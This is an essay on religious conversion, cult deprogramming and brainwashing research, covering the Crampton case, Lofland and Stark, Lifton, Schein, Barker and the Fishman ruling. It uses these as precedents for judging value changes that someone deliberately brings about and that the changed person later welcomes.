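# Religious conversion, radicalization and deprogramming as precedents for judging induced changes of values

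## Why is it hard to judge a change of values that the changed person welcomes?

People sometimes come to care about quite different things because someone else set out to change them. Missionaries win converts, and prison programmes try to talk militants out of their beliefs. Many people who change this way later say they are glad of it. Philosophers ask when such a change is acceptable and how much the person's gladness should count. Many real cases come from religious history and the courts, and they offer precedents for judging newer ways of changing what people care about, through brain devices or AI systems.

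In 1973 Kathy Crampton (Kathe in the court papers) was 19 and belonged to the Love Israel Family, or Church of Armageddon, a commune in Seattle. Its founder, Paul Erdmann, had taken the name Love Israel, and Crampton had become Corinth Israel. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Love Israel Family Timeline*, members gave up their possessions, their birth names and most contact with their relatives. They believed they were eternal and refused to acknowledge their dates of birth, and some were jailed for refusing to tell the police.

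That June she was out jogging with her mother, who was visiting, when two men pulled her into a van. Her mother had planned the abduction with Ted Patrick, who had introduced deprogramming about two years earlier. LeMoult (1978), in *Deprogramming Members of Religious Sects*, defines the practice as seizing and confining members of religious groups and pressuring them intensely until they renounce their affiliation. Her mother had also agreed to let a television crew record it. On the drive south Crampton escaped several times and asked people she met to call the police, but her captors told them that they were rescuing her from a "cult" and took her back. In Los Angeles she resisted for several days and demanded her rights. Patrick stopped the filming. The deprogrammers decided that she must be possessed and brought in a professional exorcist, after which she seemed to give way. Soon afterwards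 she escaped again and hitchhiked back to the Family, where she later received the name Dedication because of what she had been through. *Ted Patrick Acquitted* (1973), published in Christianity Today that August, the month CBS broadcast the story, reported that the deprogramming was "declared a success" before she escaped.

Crampton gave, or seemed to give, several verdicts on the Family. We don't know what she would have said before she joined, though her parents clearly thought they knew. As a member, she plainly supported the Family and opposed her removal. At the end of the deprogramming, she appeared to say the opposite. Back in Seattle, she supported the Family again and said she had merely decided to go along with the deprogramming.

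That last account is weakly sourced. The World Religions and Spirituality Project takes it from a 1995 magazine piece in which a fellow member, Serious Israel, told the story to an interviewer more than twenty years after the event and from inside the group. It may still be true. Crampton had run whenever she could before the exorcism and ran again soon after it, as one would expect of someone who was pretending. But the same behaviour also fits a tired young woman whose captors really did persuade her for a short while, and who changed back once she was away from them.

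The timing of a verdict is a poor general reason to prefer it. Surely her latest verdict is impressive because she acted on it with nobody guarding her, and the fact that it came last adds little. If Patrick had caught her again and changed her mind for good, the latest verdict would have been the one he wanted. A rule that the latest verdict counts therefore favors whoever is most persistent. A rule favoring the earliest verdict, the one the parents wanted to restore, would condemn every convert who once disliked the faith he now holds.

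### How each side discounts the other's witness

Both sides in these disputes had a way to dismiss a verdict they disliked. For *Deprogramming*, Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall (1977) interviewed leaders of the organisations that parents had formed against the new groups. These leaders argued that a member had not really converted. Deception and exhaustion had produced a "pseudo-conversion", and the member could now act only at a manipulator's direction, so religious freedom did not apply. Clark, a sympathetic psychiatrist cited in the paper, distinguished a member's "original" personality from the "imposed" one and told a committee of the Vermont legislature that deprogramming restored the original. If they were right, Crampton's demands to be let go were symptoms, and she began to speak for herself again when she surrendered. Shupe and colleagues drew an analogy with exorcism, though Crampton's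 captors had taken the idea literally. An exorcist also holds the victim blameless and expects the true person to return once the intruder has left.

The groups turned the parents' argument against deprogramming. *Deprogramming or The Freedom to Make Up Your Own Mind*, an article in the Hare Krishna movement's magazine, Back to Godhead, describes a Mr Eisenberg who was held captive in a hotel room for a few days and came out, it reports mockingly, free of "mind control" and "able to think again". According to the article, he gave in to pressure, and repeating his family's line then spared him responsibility for what he had done. The source is partisan, but its argument has the same form as the parents': his approval of the change is a product of the change, so it should be disregarded.

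It can be reasonable to doubt a convert's approval of the change, since people do say things under pressure that they do not believe, and do stay with companions who have worn them down. But such doubt needs evidence about how the person came to approve, and disliking their verdict is not evidence of that. Shupe and colleagues reconstruct an argument that includes nothing about what actually happened to the convert: my daughter has taken up a strange religion; only strange people would take it up willingly; my daughter is not strange; so somebody must have brainwashed her. LeMoult, a lawyer firmly opposed to deprogramming, saw parents infer brainwashing from a change of clothes and manner alone, when in his view their children had simply converted.

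### The problem and its terms

After most changes of mind, a person can still judge the change by a standard she held before it. A woman who gives up smoking for her health can ask a year later whether she is healthier, and her earlier self would accept the answer, because both care about health. But suppose a student joins the Love Family. Beforehand, she thinks a good life includes a degree and closeness to her parents. Afterwards, she judges her life by union with God in the present moment, and sees the lost degree as a worldly attachment she has dropped. If asked whether the change was good, she will answer by her new values, and she could hardly do so without condemning her old ones. Her earlier self would have condemned the change just as sincerely by the old values. Both can reason well from their own starting points, and neither has made a factual mistake that the other could show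 her.

Values here are what a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge choices, including choices about what to care about. A wholesale value change is a change in a person's central values, and it is hard to judge because those include the values she would use to judge the change itself. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a related account of transformative experiences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes as experiences that a person cannot know from the inside beforehand and that alter her core preferences.

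A change of values can be more or less wholesale, and some values usually survive it. According to Shupe and colleagues, Patrick rarely went into a session without his Bible. The Love Family's holy book was also the Bible, so he and a captive member could at least argue about a text they both accepted. Where enough common ground remains, the earlier and later person could in principle argue the matter out, and the problem is smaller. We would have to study converts to find out how much common ground remains in actual conversions.

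An induced change is one that another person, group, state or device deliberately brings about. Patrick's attempt to deprogram Crampton clearly qualifies. Joining the Family is a less clear case. Many members reported seeing Love Israel in visions before they met him, so it is hard to say how far anyone recruited them.

Later approval, which philosophers call "ex post endorsement", is the changed person's sincere judgement that the change was good. Prior approval, or "ex ante endorsement", is a favourable judgement of the same change by the person before undergoing it. Because later approval must be sincere, Crampton never gave it if she only went along with her deprogramming, and the difficulty in her case is then how to tell a judgement from a performance. If she meant it for a few hours, she did give later approval, but it lapsed.

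People approve of their new values at a particular time and may later change their minds, even when nobody is holding them captive. When Brian Allen joined the Love Family and became Logic Israel, he wrote to his relatives that this would be his last letter: "I have found my true home and I am happy." New members' families regularly received such letters, so the wording may partly reflect custom, but there is no particular reason to doubt that he meant it. In 1983 Logic helped write a letter to the leader, Love Israel, complaining about his privileges and his distance from ordinary members. Love Israel told the signatories to accept his authority or leave, and Logic was among the first to leave. Even this does not show that he regretted joining, because a person can leave a community whose leader has betrayed the values he found there and still be glad that he found them.

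### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether Crampton's conversion was "all right" may be asking whether her new values were good. The Family taught that love is the answer and that all people are one, but its charter also gave men authority over women. One can admire the teachings about love and unity and reject male authority without knowing how she came to accept either.

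Or the question may be whether she was better off, and on that the Love Family's record is mixed. Two members died in January 1972 after breathing toluene, a solvent, from plastic bags. Serious illness could go untreated because the elders saw sickness as a sign of doubt. But the sociologist Robert Balch, cited by the World Religions and Spirituality Project, pointed out that some members who had been heavy drug users credited the Family with getting them off drugs.

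The remaining question is whether the change was legitimate, meaning that it was brought about in an acceptable way, whether or not the resulting values are good. Both legitimate and illegitimate changes can lead to good or bad values. Captors might browbeat a man into kindness, and another man might reason his way to cruelty on his own. Only the first man's change is illegitimate, although he ends up with better values.

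Patrick's trial for kidnapping shows how easily the questions are confused. He conceded the abduction and pleaded necessity, the defence that a person may break a law to prevent a greater evil. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *U.S. v. Patrick* (1976), the trial judge, Walter McGovern, ruled in December 1974 that the defence depended on whether Crampton's parents reasonably believed she was in imminent danger. He found that they did believe this and that the defence extended to Patrick, whom they had hired. He made no finding on whether the facts alleged by either side were true. He acquitted Patrick, and the appeal court held that the government could not appeal. McGovern thus excused the way Patrick had tried to change Crampton because of her parents' belief about how she was faring. Nobody established whether that belief was correct, and the test did not consider her own opinion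 of her situation.

### What a precedent can do

One use of a case like Crampton's is as evidence of how such changes go, such as how long they take or how well they last once the pressure stops. Crampton's return shows that persuasion can fail to last even when it looks complete to the persuaders, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that the few deprogrammings of Love Family members mostly failed. By the time of the broadcast, Patrick was claiming more than 100 successes, but that figure relies on his own word and his own idea of success.

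Precedents can also test principles. Suppose a change is legitimate whenever the changed person later sincerely approves of it. If Mr Eisenberg meant what he said, this principle makes his captivity in the hotel room legitimate. Most readers will probably reject that conclusion, and they must then abandon the principle or add a condition to it. This method depends on the judgements it starts from, and in this field they have not always been firm. In August 1973 a New York jury took less than two hours to acquit Patrick of unlawfully imprisoning Daniel Voll, a 20-year-old whose Lutheran parents wanted him out of a small charismatic fellowship. Christianity Today reported that Dean Kelley of the National Council of Churches testified at the trial that using force on his own daughter in such a situation would be among the gravest offences against her that he could think of. The jurors were applying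 an instruction about what the parents reasonably believed, so their verdict is a poor guide to what they thought of the act itself. Still, the two reactions are a reason not to assume that everyone starts from the same judgements.

The word "cult" can bias these judgements before anyone has examined a case. A law review article of the late 1970s, *Legal Issues in Deprogramming Cultists*, uses it for any of an estimated 200 to 2,000 new American groups with unorthodox beliefs or practices and a close communal life. The tenfold range suggests that nobody was sure which groups to count. Patrick also worked on people outside such groups, including a woman whose mother opposed her coming marriage and a college teacher whose mother disliked her far-left politics, according to Time's *Religion: Cultnaper* (1980). Scholars mostly prefer "new religious movement", which leaves open whether a given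 group deceives or harms its members.

Each principle can be tested on the same five standard cases, which differ in how fast the change comes, how much pressure others apply and whether the person can leave. In the first two cases, "conversion" means a wholesale change of values in which a person takes up a new religious or comparable outlook.

- A seeker reads, prays and talks with believers for years, and gradually converts.
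- A sudden convert changes in a day, as Saul does on the road to Damascus in the New Testament.
- A recruit joins a high-pressure group, which fills her time and loosens her other ties, and she comes to share its outlook.
- A former member of such a group, whose family had deprogrammers confine her until she renounced it, now says that they gave her back her mind.
- A detainee goes through a state programme of deradicalization, which aims to make him give up his extremist beliefs, and at the end of it he tells the officials who will decide on his release that he has done so.

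## How do people convert, and what changes in them?

Much of the sociology of conversion starts from a study of one small group on the American West Coast. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, described the first American followers of a self-proclaimed Korean messiah, using invented names for the people and places. The group later became famous as the Unification Church, or the "Moonies". The study drew on observation inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and on interviews with converts, relatives and workmates. Lofland and Stark had complete information on 15 of the group's 21 converts at the end of that period.

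They proposed seven conditions, each of which further reduces the number of people who might convert. They held that a full conversion needs all seven, and that the seven together seem to be enough.

Three of the conditions concern the person before she meets the group. First, she has long felt acutely that her life falls short of what she wants. Elmer, who worked in a plywood factory, wanted to be a learned man and an inventor but had twice failed at college. His workmate Merwin had planned a financial empire and gone bankrupt. Lofland and Stark conceded that many people endure worse, so such frustration explains little by itself. Second, she must be inclined to understand her troubles in religious terms. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, and never decided whether to accept the religious or the psychiatric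 account of his troubles. Third, she must already be a religious seeker who is dissatisfied with the ordinary churches. One convert used to attend Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist service in the evening.

The other four depend on how she meets the group. She meets it at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of a course of study, when old obligations have lapsed. She then makes friends with members, often while she still doubts what they teach. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the doctrine to America, recalled that while she was among the Korean followers she "could not agree with the message intellectually", although she felt at one with it spiritually. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion finally meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

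Her ties to people outside must also be weak, or at least not keep her from joining. A newly married student who had grown close to the members came to a meeting in tears to say he was leaving for his wife's sake. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it. The last condition, intensive daily contact, turns people who say they believe into people who give the movement their time and money. Miss Lee's first American recruits professed belief for many months, but they committed fully only after she moved in with two of them, a short walk from the rest.

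### How the model fared

Lofland and Stark warned that a model built on so few converts might not generalize. A year later, Lofland nevertheless called its application "universal," as Snow and Phillips (1980) note in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*. By 1978, according to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland described the model as only an example of how to build one for a single movement.

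Snow had spent a year and a half as a nominal convert in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll and mostly kept their ordinary homes and jobs. He and Phillips also took a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, and 330 of these gave the details they needed on outlook, turning points and recruitment. The newspaper existed partly to win recruits, so the sample over-represents the most enthusiastic members.

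Snow and Phillips found little support for the conditions about the person's earlier life. Only 22 per cent of the converts had looked at life in religious terms or been seekers beforehand. Sixty-nine per cent recalled "spiritual" problems such as a lack of purpose, but Snow and Phillips pointed out that this means little without a comparison group. In a 1957 survey of American adults, about 75 per cent reported problems in raising their children and 41 per cent in their marriages.

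A few researchers did make comparisons, and their results conflict. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) cites two of them. Max Heirich found that people who had joined the Catholic Pentecostal movement reported high tension, but no more than similar people who had not joined. Marc Galanter found that participants in a Unification Church workshop scored lower on well-being than matched non-members. Unhappiness may well draw people towards some groups, but there is no good case that conversion generally requires it.

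Weak outside ties did not prove to be a condition of conversion in Nichiren Shoshu either. Its leaders urged members to cultivate friends and family as future converts, and 82 per cent of the sample had joined through a friend or relative. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including the two described here, and found weakened outside ties in six. Most of these six involved groups that the public looked down on and that expected members to give up jobs and families. Bonds with group members mattered in eight of the ten, and heavy involvement in the group mattered wherever the researchers had evidence about it.

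There are two reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong support for friendship and company. First, Greil and Rudy discounted one of the two exceptions on friendship, the Mormon study, because they doubted that its subjects had really converted, and Snow and Phillips raised the same doubt about the other, a UFO group. If we refuse to count a change without friendships as a conversion, friendship becomes necessary by definition. Second, the complaint about comparison groups applies here too. To know how much friendship contributes to conversion, we would need to know how many people had friends in Nichiren Shoshu and never joined. Galanter did compare people who joined the Unification Church with people who attended its workshop but did not join, and the joiners had fewer outside affiliations, so the point about outside ties seems sound for that group at least.

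Lofland and Stark thought the group they studied offered seekers few advantages over other unusual religions. They thought it was just present and able to befriend them. If they were right, what a seeker comes to value depends partly on who happens to turn up. Chance plays a similar part in most people's first values, which come from whoever brings them up.

### Converts who are struck and converts who search

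In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the philosopher and psychologist William James sorted conversions by how much the convert's own will contributes. In the volitional type, the change is "usually gradual" and happens "piece by piece", as *Defining Transformative Experiences* quotes him. In conversion by self-surrender, the person stops striving and the change seems to happen to them, often all at once. James did not think the two types were radically different, because even a slow, deliberate conversion includes moments of self-surrender.

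The person who reads and prays for years fits the volitional type, and Saul on the road to Damascus fits the other. But slow conversions aren't always more deliberate than sudden ones. A man can drift into his wife's church over ten years without ever deciding to join, while someone else can decide in an afternoon.

The sociologist James Richardson put control at the centre when he contrasted two research traditions in 1985. The older one treats the convert as passive, someone to whom things happen. The newer one, as Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) summarize it, stresses a gradual and rational process of active search and self-realization. (Whether converting can be rational is a separate dispute, which Faulkner (2020), in *The nature and rationality of conversion*, takes up.)

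An active seeker may try out the role of a convert before believing what the group teaches. Greil and Rudy cite a study suggesting that people can commit to taking part in Hare Krishna long before they understand or accept its teachings, and another in which active members of a UFO group persistently doubted their leaders' worldview. Snow and Machalek (1983) therefore object to counting every member of a group as a convert. A parent or court that infers a change of mind from new clothes and a new manner makes the same mistake.

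A seeker who tries out a role still does not control the result. Someone who chants every day among believers just to see what it is like may find after a year that she believes.

### Traits, goals and meaning

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed research on personality change and religious conversion. They concluded that conversion barely affects basic traits, such as how outgoing, anxious or conscientious a person is, but that it can profoundly change goals, feelings, attitudes and behaviour, as well as a person's identity and sense of what life means. This seemed to hold for sudden and gradual conversions, for active and passive ones, and for old religions and new movements.

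So a shy and anxious student who joins the Love Family will probably still be shy and anxious, but may want quite different things. Parents who say their daughter has become a different person could be right that her values have changed but wrong about her temperament. On this evidence, conversion can change the standards she would use to judge the conversion itself.

Most of the studies behind the review questioned people only once, or only after they had converted, so they have trouble showing whether converts differed from other people all along. Dolan (2018), writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a better-designed study, in which C. Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues followed 711 Chinese people from 2009 to 2012. At the start, 455 of them were not Christians, and 46 of these converted. The researchers found no evidence that the future converts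 had differed from the others in personality or values, but conversion was associated with changes in personal values and psychological symptoms. With only 46 converts, the study could easily have missed small differences at the start, but it doesn't support the idea that converts already hold their new values and merely look for a group that shares them.

The overall evidence remains less firm than the 1999 review might suggest. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024) called the existing research inconclusive in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, which used eleven rounds of data on about 20,000 Dutch adults.

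Researchers have also followed people who leave a religion. PsyPost reports that leavers shifted towards liberal politics and that their views did not differ significantly from those of people who had never been religious. Changes in their feelings seem to vary from person to person. In a study that the British Psychological Society describes, anxiety fell for some leavers but not for others, and the researchers warned against treating loss of faith as conversion in reverse. This is a reason to doubt that removing people from a group simply returns them to how they were before they joined.

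### What a convert's own history can show

Most studies of conversion have had to rely on what converts say afterwards, and their memories may be faulty. The best protection against this is to question people before they join or leave a religion. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* uses measurements of 502 people from about eight years before and eight years after the time when some of them left their childhood religion.

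Greil and Rudy cite the sociologist James Beckford, who argued in 1978 that converts construct their histories to make their experience appealing and convincing to others. Snow and Machalek called the process biographical reconstruction. McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives* quotes their description, in which converts discard some parts of the past, redefine others and put the pieces together in ways they could not have conceived before. One Nichiren Shoshu member said he had thought he was "pretty cool" before he joined, but after chanting for a while he saw that he had been "a total loser".

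If a convert says he joined because he was miserable, a sociologist may record misery as a cause of his conversion when he actually came to see his past that way through converting. Turning points raise the same difficulty. In Snow and Phillips's sample, 72 per cent of the testimonies mentioned an event such as a divorce or a lost job, but converts seldom called these events turning points. They usually used the term for a moment after they had joined. One young woman chose the moment at a convention when the movement's leader waved in her direction and she waved back.

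McKinnon goes further and argues that the 1965 model itself has the shape of a story, in which a hero with a problem looks for an answer, reaches a turning point and finds it. Any story needs a problem to start it, whether or not the teller felt one at the time. The dates lend this some support, because Miss Lee's first five American converts, whose lives supply most of the paper's detailed histories, had joined before the observation began. Lofland and Stark had to reconstruct those histories afterwards, though they could also ask families and workmates.

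But a retold past need not be false. A woman who gives up drinking may realize only then that she had been an alcoholic for years. The Nichiren Shoshu member may likewise have been unhappier than he noticed. His memory of having felt fine also dates from after his conversion, and a story in which chanting reveals hidden misery suits the movement. Snow and Phillips therefore show that converts' reports of earlier tension are poor evidence, but not that the tension was absent. McKinnon adds that people who later leave a faith tell a different story about the same years, and that having left makes their story neither more nor less true.

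Greil and Rudy sensibly suggest trusting converts more about events than about motives or feelings. It is much easier to check a man's claim that he met the group soon after moving to San Francisco than his claim that he was under great strain at the time. Merwin certainly went bankrupt, but it is less certain that this drew him to Miss Lee. The same caution applies when a convert says that her life is better now, since she may be describing her old life in her new group's terms.

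### How much of the change is the convert's own doing?

Snow and Phillips saw little evidence that most conversions of the time were coerced, though this does not settle whether recruiters can "brainwash" people. They assumed that most converts had been curious about the group to begin with, but curiosity does not explain how an interest comes to take over a life. For that, they looked to constant contact with committed members. Nichiren Shoshu had recruiters look after the newcomers they brought in by answering their questions, taking them to meetings and visiting them at home to help them chant. The movement warned that newcomers who lost this contact were likely to leave.

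Converts usually decide for themselves whether to go to a meeting, take up a practice or move in. They have much less control over how these steps will affect them, and members who have watched many newcomers may be better able to predict the effects. Converts also don't always know whom they are dealing with. Early Unification recruiters went to other groups' religious gatherings posing as fellow seekers. Anyone who befriended a recruiter there chose to do so, but with a false impression of what the recruiter wanted.

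Lofland and Stark describe an unmarried German woman who had come to believe tepidly but lived in her own flat. The group's members knew that people who lived with them tended to become committed, so they spent about eleven months applying "subtle and not-so-subtle pressures" to get her to move into the communal house. She eventually decided to move under this pressure. Within two months she was wholly dedicated and wondered why she had not given up her self-centred life earlier, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

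## Can recruiters change people's beliefs against their will?

The German woman in Lofland and Stark's study held out for about eleven months, moved in under pressure and was soon glad she had. By the 1970s many parents would have said that the group had brainwashed her. Calling it brainwashing implies that she never really decided anything, because other people had put the new beliefs into her with a technique she could not resist. If recruiters had such a technique, their converts' later approval would be very weak evidence, but if they did not, dismissing that approval requires a different reason.

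### Prisoners in China and Korea

The American journalist Edward Hunter brought "brainwashing" into English in 1950, translating a colloquial Chinese phrase. The Chinese Communists called their programme of study, criticism and confession "thought reform", and meant it to remake students and intellectuals as well as prisoners. Americans became alarmed during the Korean War, when captured airmen confessed to germ warfare. At the end of the war, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while about 4,400 returned. Those who refused were less than half of one per cent of the survivors, and most of them later left China.

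The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Twenty-five were Westerners, mostly just out of Chinese prisons, and 15 were Chinese who had left the country after going through thought reform. Interrogators had kept some of the prisoners awake for days in chains, while cellmates who were further along in their own reform shouted at them to confess. Lifton drew from these histories eight features of a setting that aims at total control of thought:

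- Milieu control: the authorities decide what people hear and read and whom they talk to.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that seem spontaneous and appear to prove the group's higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: everything is either pure or impure, and members always fall short.
- The cult of confession: members confess over and over, sometimes to things they never did.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and also supposedly scientific.
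- Loading the language: stock phrases bring any awkward discussion to an end.
- Doctrine over person: when a member's own experience conflicts with the doctrine, the experience must give way.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders may have none.

Many people now use Lifton's list to check whether a group is a cult. The list is useful for describing a group, but a group could match all eight features and still change few minds. Lifton thought the popular view of the method as irresistible was misleading. Most of the Westerners he met had come out frightened and confused, but few had become Communists. A Jesuit he calls Father Simon was unusual because he still sympathized with his captors years later.

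The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers in 1953 as they were released from prison camps in Korea, and later studied civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), he divided the process of changing a prisoner's outlook into three steps, adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. The first, unfreezing, removes whatever holds the person's present outlook in place. In the camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, held back letters from home and used informers, so that prisoners stopped trusting one another. In the second step, changing, the prisoner looks for a way out of his distress and finds it in a new view of himself, often by copying a cellmate who has already accepted it. In the third, refreezing, he fits the new view into the rest of his personality and relationships, which requires other people to confirm it.

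Schein's scheme helps to explain why so few of the changes lasted. A prisoner who returned to the United States had nobody around him to confirm his new belief that he had been an imperialist spy. Schein thought the Chinese had achieved little for their effort, and he found far more collaboration than conversion. He also didn't consider their method exotic, since convents and companies change their recruits in similar ways.

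The evidence of failure is stronger for the soldiers than for Lifton's Chinese subjects. We know what nearly every surviving American prisoner did at the end of the war. But Lifton's Chinese subjects had all left China, and people whom thought reform had won over had much less reason to leave. Thought reform may have worked quite well on those who stayed among other believers.

### How many people walked away

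None of this research covered recruiters whose listeners could go home. The best evidence on them comes from studies of the Unification Church, which invited strangers to a short residential workshop and then asked those who were interested to stay for longer ones. In a 1980 study, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 people who started a series of these workshops in the United States. The sociologist Eileen Barker, in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), followed about 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979.

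| Stage | Galanter | Barker |
|---|---|---|
| Began the first workshop | 104 | about 1,000 |
| Went on to the second | 30 | about 300 |
| Went on to the third | 18 | about 180 |
| Joined | 9 | 80 to 100 |
| Still members two years later | not followed so long | 40 to 50 |

Just under 9 per cent of the guests in Galanter's study joined. The group was small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 16 per cent, but Barker's much larger group gives a similar figure. At least nine in ten of the people who attended the lectures and received the friendly attention did not join. Of those who joined in London, about half or somewhat more had left within two years.

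These numbers rule out a technique that works on everyone who attends. Barker also argued that if the workshop alone produced converts, everyone who went through it should have responded the same way. They responded very differently, so something they brought with them must have mattered. She looked for signs that the joiners were simply weak or suggestible and found none. People who seemed that way tended not to join, or to leave soon after.

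But a workshop can cause one guest's conversion even if it would have failed with another. Hardly any of the London guests would have become full-time missionaries that year if nobody had invited them, so the workshops surely made the difference for most who joined. The percentages show that most people could resist, but not how the others came to agree. A swindler who cheats 50 people has still cheated them, even if he approached a thousand.

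The rates at each stage are also hard to interpret. In Galanter's study, 29 per cent of people went on after the first workshop, 60 per cent of those went on after the second, and half of the people in the third then joined. Both later rates could be higher than the first because the doubters had left early and the rest were keen all along, because each extra week of company made it harder to say no, or, probably, for both reasons.

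Critics of Barker complained that the church had paid for her to attend several of its conferences. That is a fair reason to want an independent check, which Galanter's similar figures provide. Neither count measures deception, which is a more serious limit. Around San Francisco, recruiters for the same church often hid its name from their guests, which later led to lawsuits. Someone who stays for three weeks because she doesn't know who her hosts are has not had her will broken, though she might well object to how the recruiters got her there.

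### Margaret Singer's task force and the Fishman case

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) asked the clinical psychologist Margaret Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion and control. Singer had worked with Schein on returned prisoners of war and was a leading theorist of coercive persuasion by cults. The task force finished its report in November 1986. It condemned new religious movements, which it called cults, for using brainwashing to recruit and control their members.

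On 11 May 1987 the APA's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa, wrote that psychologists should not use the word "brainwashing" because it explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey Fisher, found some of the reasoning almost ridiculous. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue itself.

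The board had turned down one report and, in its last remark, expressly left the wider question open. That makes it hard to treat this memo as the profession's verdict against the theory, as people who reject the theory often do. The APA had been just as cautious a few weeks earlier. In February 1987 it had signed a brief opposing Singer's views in a California case, but in March it moved to withdraw its name because the task force had not finished. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe sued the APA and others in 1992, alleging a conspiracy against them, and lost.

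Courts had to decide whether to let experts present the theory to juries. The defendant in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), Steven Fishman, had joined other small shareholders in suing large companies and kept the settlement money for himself, according to the Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne. Fishman argued that the Church of Scientology, which was not a party to the case, had brainwashed him, so that he could not form sound judgements at the time. He offered Singer and Ofshe as witnesses, and the government asked the federal court in northern California to exclude their theory.

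Judge D. Lowell Jensen applied what was then the usual test for new scientific evidence, whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the theory, and decided that they did not. Lifton and Schein had studied people whom the Chinese held by force, and the field was at best divided on Singer and Ofshe's extension of the idea to groups that did not hold people by force. So Jensen barred testimony that relied on thought reform by religious groups. Another federal judge refused to let Singer testify in a similar case the next year.

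Introvigne, who runs a research centre on new religions and has campaigned against brainwashing theories for decades, describes the ruling as a finding that brainwashing is not a meaningful scientific concept. That overstates the ruling, because a theory can lack general acceptance and still be true. The ruling is good evidence of what most specialists thought in 1990, but weaker evidence of what happens inside a group.

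To excuse Fishman, the theory would also have to show that the group had damaged his capacity to judge. Evidence that he had come to care about different things would not be enough, because someone whose values have changed completely can still know that he is committing fraud.

### The cost of leaving

In articles of the late 1990s and in *Misunderstanding Cults*, a 2001 collection he edited with Thomas Robbins, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing is mainly a way of keeping members and has little to do with recruiting them. He thus gave up the claim about recruitment, which had fared worst. According to Langone (2003), in *Inner Experience and Conversion*, Zablocki's point is that people enter such groups by many routes, and that the groups are distinctive in how hard they are to leave. Michael Langone had sat on Singer's task force, and by 2003 he accepted that some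 people convert even to cultic groups without anyone manipulating them.

Leaving any close community brings some hardship. Members of the Love Family had given up their possessions, so a person who left might have no money and no friends outside. Zablocki was interested in a further obstacle, which the group creates within the member. Through something like the process Lifton described, she comes to depend on the group for her sense of who she is, until life outside seems unbearable or unimaginable. She would then feel trapped even if she were physically free to leave. Zablocki thought this was rare, and that a group would make the effort only for members it badly wanted to keep.

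Barker's later figures are relevant to this claim, but her workshop figures aren't, because people who never joined were never subject to the process. If about half of the new members left within two years, leaving cannot have been very hard for most of them. Zablocki could answer that the process takes longer than that or affects only an inner core. He may be right, but then the theory applies to far fewer people than the parents' organisations had in mind.

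The sociologist Janja Lalich spent about ten years in the Democratic Workers Party, a small and very strict Marxist group in California. In *Bounded Choice* (2004) she compared it with Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves together in 1997. She argued that committed members still make choices, often carefully, but only among the options that the group's outlook leaves open. A charismatic leader and a belief system that promises complete transformation set the goal, and rules and constant pressure from other members keep everyone's conduct in line with it. Eventually a member judges everything by the group's standards, even her own doubts about the group, which she treats as personal failings.

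A member of Heaven's Gate could therefore sincerely approve of having joined, and we would learn very little from her approval. Lalich's account also explains intelligent and energetic members better than the theory that members are zombies.

The stronger versions of the idea have trouble explaining what happened in her own party. In the mid-1980s its members expelled their leader and dissolved the organisation, so they must have kept or found some standard by which to judge the leader. Bounded choice is therefore best understood as a matter of degree, and members can overcome the bounds while still in the group.

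Other critics attacked the restatements more directly. In the same 2001 collection, the psychologist Dick Anthony, who had helped the prosecution in Fishman's case, argued that Zablocki still relied on the old picture of an overpowered will, which Lifton's and Schein's research did not support. The sociologist David Bromley thought that "brainwashing" and "conversion" were rival political stories about the same events, and that people choose between them based on whether they like the group.

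Bromley's point is a good warning, but the events can still differ. A group that holds back a member's letters treats her differently from one that posts them, whatever anyone thinks of its theology. Leaving a marriage or a monastery can also be terribly hard, and we do not usually conclude that someone has brainwashed the spouse or the monk. Every wholesale change of values makes going back hard, because the person would have to give up what she now cares about most. Difficulty in leaving is therefore a poor sign, on its own, that something went wrong, and how the difficulty arose matters more. A member who dreads leaving because she loves the life is in a quite different position from one who dreads it because other members told her that her parents would die if she went.

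### Psychological subjection in French law

France wrote a related idea into its criminal law in 2001. The law allowed courts to dissolve organizations whose activities create, maintain or exploit the "psychological or physical subjection" of participants, according to a summary by the legal service of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2001-504 du 12 juin 2001*, 2001). It also made it a crime to fraudulently abuse a person's ignorance or weakness, and counted subjection as a kind of weakness. Prosecutors had to show that somebody had taken advantage of the victim's state, for example by getting her to sign over her house.

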